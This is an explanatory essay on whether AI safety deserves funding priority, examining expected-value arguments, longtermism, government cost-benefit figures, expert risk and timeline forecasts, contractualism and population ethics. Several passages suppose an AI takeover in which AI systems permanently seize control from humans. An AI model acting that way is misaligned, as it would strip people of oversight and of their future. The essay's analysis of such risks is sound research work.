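# How the case for AI safety work depends on contested philosophical premises

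## The argument for prioritizing AI risk, its premises, and an example to test them on

Cause prioritization means comparing problems by how much good additional money or work on each would do. A philanthropist with a billion dollars could buy bednets against malaria, campaign for better treatment of farm animals, or fund research and policy work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Some philosophers, donors and AI researchers put AI safety at or near the top of the list. Their case depends partly on factual claims about how dangerous AI is, how soon the danger will come, and whether anyone can do much about it. Its other premises are philosophical, and philosophers dispute nearly all of them.

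An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. AI could cause extinction directly, or it could cause an AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control from humans, whether or not humans die out. A takeover that left people alive would still be an existential catastrophe if the resulting world were worth far less than the one humans could otherwise have had.

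### The argument in five premises

The standard argument runs as follows.

1. Advanced AI may cause an existential catastrophe, perhaps soon.
2. Additional work can lower the chance of this.
3. The catastrophe would cost a vast future as well as the lives of people now living.
4. Lives in that future count fully.
5. Under uncertainty, expected value should guide choice.

Together, these premises make work on AI risk look far better than almost anything else a donor could fund. The first three are empirical, although the third also raises the philosophical questions of whether the future would be worth having and whose lives in it matter. The fourth and fifth are entirely philosophical.

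Expected value is the average of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, explain it with a lottery ticket: a 1% chance of winning £300 is worth 0.01 × £300, or £3. The same arithmetic gives the value of a programme that lowers a risk:

value of a programme = change in probability × (value if we survive − value if we do not)

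The second term in the bracket, which is subtracted, is roughly zero after extinction in terms of human welfare, but it may be well above or below zero after an AI takeover. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, point out that a takeover need not shrink the future population, because an AI system pursuing its own goals might settle other star systems and fill them with AI workers who could have moral status. How bad a takeover would be therefore depends on how those lives would go.

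The fourth premise combines the claim that timing does not matter with the claim that it is good for additional happy people to exist. To support the first, Greaves and colleagues offer a choice between saving one person from torture ten years from now and saving two people from torture in a hundred years, with no other consequences. They think it clear that one should save the two. But those two people will exist whichever choice is made, so the example cannot settle the second claim. Preventing extinction mostly means letting additional happy people exist. This is a large gain on the total view, which holds that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. On the narrow person-affecting view, creating a happy person is not in itself good, so there is no such gain. Greaves and colleagues concede that the case for reducing extinction risk "hangs on our moral view."

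The second and third premises also assume that something done now can still make a difference in a thousand years. Most effects of most acts fade. Greaves and colleagues compare the exceptions to a golf ball that the wind pushes around a putting green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Extinction would last in this way, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve a second time. Rule by an AI system that can copy itself without limit may also be permanent.

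Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill defend a more demanding view, strong longtermism, on which far-future effects mainly determine which of our options are best. They apply it to "the most important decision situations facing agents today", in which a society or an individual decides how to spend money that could go to any cause, or a person chooses a career. In those situations, they hold, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. They count the far future as starting about a century after the decision. They are comparing near-term benefits with far-future ones, and do not think near-term benefits are small in themselves.

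To quantify the argument, they assume that options should be judged by their expected value and outcomes by their total welfare. They argue that the conclusion still holds under several changes to both assumptions. They are less sure that it holds if very small probabilities are treated differently, and they single out the treatment of these probabilities as an assumption that "may be essential".

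### A billion-dollar programme

Suppose that a $1 billion programme lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the programme saves 8 billion ÷ 10,000 = 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. The figure of 800,000 is an average, because the programme has a 9,999-in-10,000 chance of changing nothing and a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving everyone.

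The calculation can also include future people. To err on the low side, Greaves and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future would hold 10^17 people, and a 0.1% chance of it adds 10^14, or a hundred trillion, to the expected number. Greaves and MacAskill reach the same total by assuming a million years with ten billion people per century. They treat this as a deliberately restricted estimate because it leaves out space settlement and conscious software, and they favour a figure of at least 10^24.

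On the cautious figure of 10^14 future lives, the programme adds 10^14 ÷ 10,000 = 10 billion lives in expectation, at a cost of ten cents each. It also saves an expected 800,000 people now alive, which is too few to noticeably change either result.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that saving a life with bednets costs about $4,000. The programme is then about three times as good as bednets if only present people count, and about 40,000 times as good if future people count too. Changing one input at a time shows how much each advantage depends on it. Reducing the weight of future people, even to zero, cannot raise the programme's cost per life saved above $1,250. To argue for a higher cost, one has to dispute the assumed risk reduction or hold that the future would be bad.

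The AI programme has a case even without counting future generations, unlike work on some other existential risks. Greaves and colleagues also discuss a $20 billion asteroid deflection system that would cut the chance of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. If we count 10^14 future people, the system costs $400 per expected life saved. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, it saves an expected 4,000 lives at $5 million each. Asteroid defence on that scale therefore depends almost entirely on future generations to compete with bednets on cost-effectiveness.

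The 1-in-10,000 figure is stipulated, not measured. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence of how much a billion dollars of AI safety work reduces the risk. They give two estimates that they regard as very conservative: the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse over the coming century is at least 0.1%, and spending $1 billion would remove at least 1% of that risk. Multiplying these gives a reduction of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the stipulated effect. The programme would then cost $12,500 per life saved if only present people count, which is worse than bednets, and $1 per life if future people count too, which is still 4,000 times better than bednets. A tenfold error in the risk reduction can therefore change the conclusion for someone who counts only present people, but not for a longtermist.

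The reduction in the example is also absolute, such as from 5% to 4.99%. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) warns against confusing this with a relative reduction, which removes a given fraction of the original risk. If the risk is 1%, an absolute cut of 1 in 10,000 averts one in every hundred catastrophes that would otherwise happen, the same fraction that Greaves and MacAskill assume, but if the risk is 10%, it averts only one in a thousand.

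### Five conclusions that can come apart

People who say that AI risk should have priority may have any of five things in mind.

| Claim | Content | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Public-spending claim | Governments should spend far more than they now do on reducing AI risk | The cost per life, against what governments already pay to prevent deaths |
| Best-donation claim | An extra philanthropic dollar does more good in AI safety than in global health, animal welfare or other causes | The cost per unit of good, against the best rival charity |
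| Overriding-priority claim | Reducing existential risk, chiefly from AI, outweighs all other altruistic aims by a wide margin | Whether the advantage runs to thousands of times or only a few |
| Delay claim | Developers should build advanced AI more slowly, so as to make it safer | Safety gained, against benefits postponed |
| Agenda claim | One kind of AI work matters most: preventing extinction, preventing takeover, improving what survives, or preventing extreme suffering | One kind of AI work against another |

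If future people are given no weight, the programme still saves lives at $1,250 each. Thorstad notes that many governments value a single year of life at tens of thousands of dollars in their cost-benefit analyses, so the public-spending claim holds easily if the stipulated risk reduction is even roughly right. The best-donation claim is weaker. The programme is three times as cost-effective as bednets, but it may not be more cost-effective than work on animal welfare, which Greaves and colleagues think is plausibly more cost-effective than health charities for humans. The overriding-priority claim fails because a factor of three is not a wide margin.

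The objections to these premises also differ in how much they weaken the argument. Thorstad lists several ways philosophers resist the longtermist conclusion, including neutrality about creating happy people, aversion to risk, discounting the welfare of future people, and duties to repair past wrongs. Many of these struggle on their own to overcome an advantage of several orders of magnitude. For example, a discount that cuts the value of future people by 99% still leaves the programme about 400 times better than bednets. But Thorstad observes that neutrality may hold against even astronomical numbers. If creating a happy life adds no value, multiplying that value by 10^14 still gives zero. Thorstad's own objection is that if high risks continue in later centuries, surviving the present danger secures much less of the future than the figure of 10^14 suggests.

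The delay claim is about how fast AI should be developed, so comparing the value of donations does not settle it. A donor could think AI safety the best use of money and still oppose a slowdown, because sick people are waiting for medicines that AI might find. Someone else could support a slowdown without thinking AI safety the best use of money. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. They asked for the ability to slow down, and a signatory need not believe that it should be used now, or that bednets are a poor use of donations. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping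 frontier development. That result is relevant to the delay claim but not to the claim that AI safety is the best donation.

A person who expects future lives to be bad on the whole is a test case for the agenda claim. Such a person has little reason to prevent extinction for the sake of later generations. Greaves and colleagues argue that this pessimist should still be a strong longtermist, because advanced AI systems may hold great influence for a very long time, and work on their values could make the future less bad. On this view, AI would still matter most, but the recommended work would shift from preventing extinction to improving the values of AI systems.

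### How likely, and how soon

Recent estimates of the risk measure different things. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records ("superforecasters"), asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid, which means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The corresponding estimates were 1% and 5% for 2050, and 0.08% and 1% for 2030. Of the risk of a catastrophe that size from any cause, the median expert attributed about 30% to AI in the slow scenario and about two thirds in the rapid one.

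These numbers are best read as an upper limit on the risk of sudden extinction, since any event that kills everyone also kills a tenth of humanity. They put no limit on the risk of a takeover in which few people die. An older survey, conducted by Grace and colleagues in 2023, came closer to covering that risk by asking AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up.

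Some individuals give higher estimates over shorter periods. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford agrees that nobody knows, because forecasters improve by checking predictions against outcomes, and nobody would be left to check if AI killed everyone. A newer project works around this problem by having AI forecasters predict smaller disasters as well. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

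If the risk is 1% or more, the programme's stipulated 1 in 10,000 matches the share of catastrophes that Greaves and MacAskill think $1 billion can avert. Most of the long-range estimates are at least compatible with a risk that high. The share itself is the less secure assumption, and none of these surveys provides evidence about it.

Forecasts of when AI will reach the relevant abilities have changed quickly, and they conflict. In April and May 2026, the same expert panel was asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do,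 the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

Six months later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a far shorter timeline. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that an AI able to replace a company's whole staff of human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, but also notes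 that many sceptics remain.

The panel's dates look too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less so. In a small example from the panel's own survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

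The case for 2027 is weaker than the forecasters' confidence suggests, though. It relies on one estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had put the probability of an acceleration as large as the one the forecasters now infer at under 4%. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median dates moved by more than 69 years when the question was about full automation of labour instead of machines able to do most human jobs.

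Transformative AI within a few years is a serious possibility, though it could also take decades. The timing matters to the philosophical argument because an imminent catastrophe would harm people who are already alive, and one can want to protect them without taking any view about future generations.

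## Whether the interests of people now alive are enough

If future generations count for nothing, the number of lives at stake falls from a hundred trillion to eight billion, and AI safety has to compete with everything else that money can do for those eight billion people. How well it competes depends on who is spending. A government compares the work with what it already pays to protect its citizens, while a donor compares it with the cheapest way to save a life anywhere in the world.

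### What governments already pay to save a life

Shulman and Thornley argue for public spending on preventing catastrophes in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they take their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%, which is 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly over the century. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, after allowing for those who will die of something else first. This is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

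Two of these steps are doubtful for AI. Ord's 10% is the probability of an existential catastrophe, which could be a takeover that leaves most people alive, but Shulman and Thornley count all of it as mass death. That makes their estimate too high. Spreading the risk evenly probably makes the estimate too low, because it puts only about one percentage point of AI risk in the coming decade. Ord reached 10% by combining a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of disaster if it is developed. If human-level AI arrives within a few years, much more of the risk falls in this decade.

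Shulman and Thornley then put a dollar value on reducing the risk. US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk, they would together pay $7 million to save one life in expectation. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of the range. At that value, cutting the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 181,500 American lives, worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume the government pays all the costs at the start and gets all the benefits after ten years, and discount at 7% a year. This leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

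They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. It passes the test if it cuts the decade's risk by at least 0.062 percentage points (about 1 in 1,600), a thirtieth of the total. They expect a cut of at least 0.1 points and think 0.5 more likely, although 0.5 would remove over a quarter of the total risk. They support the lower figure by appealing to plausibility. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

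Most of the money would go on defence against pandemics, including vaccines, protective equipment and a system that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion, so the package could be worth its cost even if the AI part were useless. On the same assumptions, that $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley also calculate that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves if they prevented only pandemics like COVID-19, which occur about once a century. The same calculation can't be made for AI because there is no comparable record of smaller AI disasters.

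The billion-dollar programme that lowers extinction risk by 1 in 10,000 passes easily. It would save an expected 33,000 American lives, valued at $117 billion at $7 million each after the same discounting. It would still pass if it lowered the risk by only 1 in a million.

### Whether the longtermist argument overshoots

Shulman and Thornley therefore advise longtermists to ask governments for a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They object that the best-known longtermist argument "overshoots", meaning that it justifies far more than the increase in spending that longtermists usually call for. The billion-dollar programme would cut extinction risk by 1 in 10,000. If each of the 10 billion expected future lives this saves were worth $7 million, the cut would be worth $70 quadrillion, or about 2,500 years of US output. A government that reasoned this way might pay researchers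 large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. It would raise taxes and cut Social Security and medical care to pay for them, which voters would not put up with for long.

They also think that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The best measures against extinction are also cheap ways to save people now alive, so they already pass a cost-benefit test. Further measures achieve less because they can only reduce the remaining risk. In one illustration, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either probability lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, and halving the other as well lowers it by only another quarter of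 a point.

Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization are an exception, since they would save few people now alive. But Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons, and $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

Ord has replied that longtermism does not have these extreme consequences. Someone who thinks that people matter equally whenever they live is no more committed to ruinous sacrifices than someone who thinks that they matter equally wherever they are born. A moral theory can limit the sacrifices it demands, especially those a government may impose. One can also think extinction especially bad for reasons that don't depend on the number of future people, such as a duty not to break a chain of 10,000 generations. The spending Ord himself proposes is moderate. He says the world spends less than a thousandth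 of a percent of its output on existential risk. He would raise this at least a hundredfold, to more than the world spends on ice cream, and perhaps to 1% of output in the longer term.

Shulman and Thornley reply that they meant only the argument from the vast number of good future lives. They agree that other longtermist arguments do not demand too much, but object that these arguments give a government no way to decide how much risk reduction a billion dollars must buy. This is a serious weakness in budgeting. Ord can consistently refuse to impose extreme sacrifices, but his refusal rests on a separate view about what people owe and what governments may demand, and that view does not provide a figure for the required risk reduction.

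### Whether to spend 1% of GDP

Spending $400 billion over a decade would take about 0.14% of US output each year. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) argues for spending much more. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when they faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is around 5% of income a year.

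This simple calculation assumes that money can remove the whole risk. Jones replaces the assumption with a model in which people who care only about themselves divide their income between consumption and safety, ahead of a single moment of danger ten years away. With his baseline settings, the risk left after spending is

remaining risk = 1% × (½ + ½ × (½)^g)

where g is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Half the risk is unavoidable at any price. Spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the avoidable part, which takes the total from 1% to 0.75%.

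With these settings, the model's best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones also ran ten million simulations with random settings, including an initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. A moderate change to the baseline, such as making spending five times less effective or setting the initial risk at 0.1%, is enough to reduce the best budget to zero.

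Even the baseline result looks too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The model seems to measure the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of safety in decades of it, which would make spending look about ten times better than it is. With consistent units, the best baseline budget would be zero. To justify any spending, it would have to be two to three times as effective, or the risk two to three times as high.

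The model is therefore weak support for spending 1% of GDP, about $280 billion a year in the United States. It is also weak evidence against smaller budgets, because its assumption about effectiveness is very pessimistic for them. Under that assumption, the first $1 billion lowers extinction risk by about 1 in 8 million, 80 times less than even Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate. The first few billion dollars should do better than that if returns diminish as steeply as Shulman and Thornley expect. The public-spending claim is well supported for budgets in the billions or low tens of billions of dollars, but much less so for hundreds of billions a year.

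None of this settles the delay claim. Jones assumes that companies will develop AI and asks only how much to spend on protection. AI may also lengthen the lives of people now alive, and Nick Bostrom weighs that benefit against the danger in a model of when superintelligence should arrive. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

### What a donor could buy instead

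A donor can save a life for far less than $7 million. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Our Top Charities*, puts the average cost at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for malaria nets. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To match this in expectation, an AI programme with the same budget must lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 40,000, since the world has eight billion people. Global health work can probably absorb $1 billion, since GiveWell directed $427 million in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026.

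The table applies both tests to a range of assumptions about what $1 billion achieves. Its last column includes only American lives, valued at $7 million each and discounted at 7% a year for ten years.

| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Cost per present life saved | Compared with $5,000 per life | Value to Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (as stipulated) | $1,250 | 4 times better | $117 billion |
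| 1 in 40,000 | $5,000 | Equal | $29 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 (Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate) | $12,500 | 2.5 times worse | $12 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $125,000 | 25 times worse | $1.2 billion |
| 1 in 8 million (implied by Jones) | $1 million | 200 times worse | $0.15 billion |

If the true effect is between 1 in 40,000 and about 1 in a million, a government should fund the programme to protect its own citizens, but a donor who cares only about people now alive should give to global health.

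Several adjustments make the donor's test harder to pass. GiveWell's charities mainly save young children, who have more years left than the average person. If a saved child gains 60 years and the average person would gain 40, the break-even point rises to about 1 in 27,000. Some people now alive will also die of other causes before any AI catastrophe, an adjustment that is small if the danger is five years away but large if it is fifty. Safety spending also has diminishing returns. If the first billion dollars lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000 and later billions are a tenth as effective, the later ones cost $12,500 per life saved.

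Effective altruists, who look for ways to do the most good per dollar, have argued about whether concern for present people is enough. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that longtermist philosophy is an inefficient way to interest people in something that could soon kill them and everyone they know. He calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which the best health charities could save for $30 million, and he expected that $30 million could buy a much bigger reduction in the risk. His break-even rate is equivalent to $1 billion for a 1-in-30,000 reduction. Alexander assumed that AI safety work easily beats this rate, which is the point in dispute.

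In the same debate, an analyst who ignored future people roughly estimated the cost of saving a life at $375 through AI safety, $1,250 through preventing nuclear war and $4,500 through global health. For animal welfare, the estimate was about $450 for the equivalent of one human life. The analyst treated these causes as about equally cost-effective, because many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The AI figure assumed that $3 billion would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk, or 1 in 3,000 per billion dollars, which is three times as optimistic as the stipulated programme. The analyst also gave a range of $125 to $1,250 per life for work on existential risk in general, taken from the target of a proposed fund. A critic objected that the target showed what donors would be willing to pay for a reduction in risk, not that anyone could achieve one at that price.

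Longtermists also have a practical reason not to base their case only on the interests of people now alive. MacAskill warned that their agreement with people who care mainly about the near term is fragile and could end as more money goes into the field. Alexander conceded that his own concern depends on a feeling that human extinction would be worse than even many billions of deaths, which gives some weight to what comes after the present generation.

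For someone without that feeling, it is unclear whether AI safety is the best donation. It may beat malaria nets, but nobody has good evidence on whether another billion dollars would lower the risk by more than 1 in 40,000. Animal welfare may be a stronger rival, since at $450 it would be almost three times as cost-effective as even the stipulated programme.

### Refusing to add up small claims

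All these comparisons add up small chances of survival across billions of people, which some moral philosophers think is a mistake. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if we cannot justify it to each person it affects. In his best-known example, a technician is receiving painful electric shocks, and we can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of the World Cup final for ten minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him however many people are watching. A common reason is that no one experiences the viewers' combined frustration, so no viewer has a complaint as large as the technician's.

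Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* extends this reasoning to risks (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets). On the version of contractualism it uses, a person's claim is stronger the more an act improves that person's own prospects. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, 200 other people each have a 1% chance, and we can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 prevents two deaths in expectation, compared with half a death for helping Amy, but Amy's claim is far stronger than any other individual's, so we should probably help her. In the same way, the report argues, we should give nets to people who face a real risk of malaria before slightly improving everyone's chance of avoiding extinction. Future people have the weakest claims, because any particular possible person is extremely unlikely to exist.

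The report concedes that AI could be an exception. If the risk to people now alive is high enough, and we can reduce it by enough, then contractualism also favors AI safety work over malaria nets. Rethink Priorities doubts that most people think AI meets both conditions.

In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about longtermism from a wider range of theories. In one of her cases, a philanthropist can either save ten dying patients or pay for AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but each person gains very little. Some of the theories she considers allow claims to be added together if they are close enough in strength, so saving ten people from quadriplegia can take priority over saving one from death. Curran argues that these more permissive theories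 also conflict with longtermism.

Her argument is much weaker against AI safety work done for people now alive. It concerns duties to help others, especially people in the far future, and she sets aside the reasons people have to protect themselves. The billion-dollar programme also lowers each living person's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, which is 200 times the reduction in her case.

Malaria nets also offer each recipient only a small chance of benefit. By GiveWell's figures of $6 per net and $5,500 per life saved, it takes about 900 nets to save one life. A net therefore does about eleven times as much for its recipient as the billion-dollar programme does for each person on Earth, or less if several people share it. This gap is much smaller than the one between an electric shock and a missed football match, so a theory that allows similar claims to be added up could still favour the AI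 programme. The gap also depends on the size of the budget, because more money for AI safety can lower the risk further for everyone, while more money for nets only protects more people. A $10 billion programme that was equally effective per dollar would do about as much for each person on Earth as a net does for its recipient.

Judging claims by each person's prospects also faces a well-known objection. Suppose one missile will kill a man alone in a field, another will kill a thousand unknown people somewhere in the world's large cities, and we can stop only one. Each city dweller has a tiny chance of being among the thousand, so the man in the field has the strongest claim, and under the theory we should save him. Most people find this absurd. The same reasoning favours a $1 million treatment for one patient who would otherwise certainly die over malaria nets that would save about 180 unidentified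 people. Bob Fischer, who co-wrote the report, accepts that the problem is bad but doesn't consider it a reason to reject the theory, because he thinks every moral theory has terrible implications somewhere. He treats contractualism as one of several theories to consult.

Even a strict contractualist can support public spending on AI safety. If American taxpayers funded the billion-dollar programme, it would cost each of them about $3. It would also reduce each taxpayer's risk of death by 1 in 10,000, a benefit worth $700 before discounting, at the lowest official value of a statistical life. No one's complaint about the tax would be as strong as each person's claim to the protection, unless the money would otherwise have gone to people in much greater danger.

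## Whether it matters that future people exist

AI safety looks tens of thousands of times better than malaria nets only if we count future people, almost none of whom will exist if humanity dies out soon. Population ethics is the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different people or different numbers of people. Its theories disagree about whether a happy life that never begins is a loss.

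Two hypothetical cases illustrate the disagreement. In a painless extinction, everyone now alive lives out a normal life but nobody is born afterwards, so the only possible loss is the future population. In a worse future, 10^14 people live after us, the same number as would have lived otherwise, but their lives are half as good as they could have been. An AI takeover might cause the second kind of loss if the AI kept or created a large population and treated it badly.

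The billion-dollar programme that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 addresses the first kind of loss. For the second, suppose that a "steering programme" also costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of the worse future by 1 in 10,000. It would raise expected welfare by the equivalent of 5 billion good lives (10^14 × ½ ÷ 10,000) without saving any lives. That is 20 cents for each life's worth of welfare, compared with about $5,000 per life saved by malaria nets.

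### Theories that add up or average welfare

Greaves, in *Population axiology*, states the main theories as formulas. Let N be the number of people who ever live and w their average lifetime welfare, with zero as the point at which a life becomes worth living. Then:

- total view: value = N × w
- average view: value = w
- critical-level view: value = N × (w − c), where c is a fixed level, usually above zero

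The three formulas give different results for extinction, but they rank any two populations of the same size in the same order. The steering programme's price therefore stays at 20 cents on all three views.

On the total view, painless extinction counts as a loss of 10^14 good lives, and the extinction programme costs 10 cents per life. The best-known difficulty for this view is the repugnant conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. For any population of very happy people, the total view implies that some much larger population would be better even though its members have lives barely worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* shows how two seemingly harmless steps, when repeated, lead to the same conclusion. The first step is to take a happy population and add people whose lives are less happy but still worth living. This harms nobody,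 so it doesn't seem to make things worse. The second is to share welfare equally, at a level slightly above the new average, which seems an improvement. Repeating both steps many times produces an enormous population in which each person has very little welfare.

The critical-level view avoids this result by requiring a new life's welfare to exceed a critical level, c, before that life improves the world. If c is half the welfare of a typical future life, each future life counts for half, and the extinction programme costs 20 cents per life's worth of welfare. But if c is a fifth higher than typical future welfare, each future life makes the world worse. The programme then saves 800,000 present lives but does harm equal to losing 2 billion good lives. Whether the programme does more good than harm therefore depends on where the critical level lies, which the Global Priorities Institute's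 *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) treats as an open question.

Greaves describes a dilemma in setting the critical level, c. A low level brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion, but a high one worsens the "sadistic conclusion" that adding some people with miserable lives can be better than adding a larger number whose lives are worth living but fall below c. A variant replaces the single level with a range. According to *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, adding a life within the range makes the new population incommensurable with the old one, meaning neither is better and they are not equally good. If typical future lives fall in the range, the extinction programme cannot be assigned a cost per life.

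The average view also implies the sadistic conclusion, since adding many lives of below-average happiness can lower the average more than adding a few miserable ones. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord describe humanity's continuation as a matter of "relative indifference" on this view, because a longer future with the same quality of life does not change the average.

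*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that the average view can still favor a large future, because the average covers everyone who ever lives, including past animals that could feel and any aliens. Tarsney and Thomas put this background population at about 10^13 or more, even when they weight animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, so that a mouse counts as a tiny fraction of a human. Counting past vertebrates equally gives at least 10^20. If those lives were worth about zero on average, a long and happy human future would raise the average, and a larger one would raise it further. With a big enough background population, the average view gives the same verdicts as a critical-level view whose level is the average welfare of that population.

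We can apply their formula to the extinction programme, keeping their assumption of a 50% chance of catastrophe and supposing that future lives are as good as present ones. With no background population, future people add nothing, so the programme costs $1,250 per present life saved. With a background of 10^13, the cost falls to 60 cents per life's worth of welfare, and with 10^20 it falls to 10 cents, the same as on the total view. The result could also reverse, because human survival would lower the average if most of the background consists of alien civilizations with wonderful lives. Many people find it hard to believe that the value of our survival depends on how aliens or prehistoric mice fared. An averagist could count only those whom our choices can still affect, but Tarsney and Thomas show that two people who do this at different times can work against each other, even when they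 share the same theory and information.

### Theories that ask who is better or worse off

Many people reject all of these formulas because a person who never exists cannot miss anything. The philosopher Jan Narveson said we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Person-affecting views build on this thought and judge outcomes by how they affect particular people.

Neutrality is hard to state without contradiction. It cannot mean that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before. If it did, adding a person at welfare 5 and adding the same person at welfare 100 would both result in worlds exactly as good as the original, and so as good as each other, although the second is plainly better. Greaves credits this argument to John Broome.

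One solution is to count only the people who will exist whatever we choose. This is a narrow view, because it compares outcomes for the same individuals. On this view, painless extinction is no loss, and the extinction programme again costs $1,250 per life. The steering programme loses its value too. Almost any large change in policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the better and worse futures would contain entirely different people. Nobody in the worse future could complain that the steering programme would have given them a better life, because under that programme they would never have been born.

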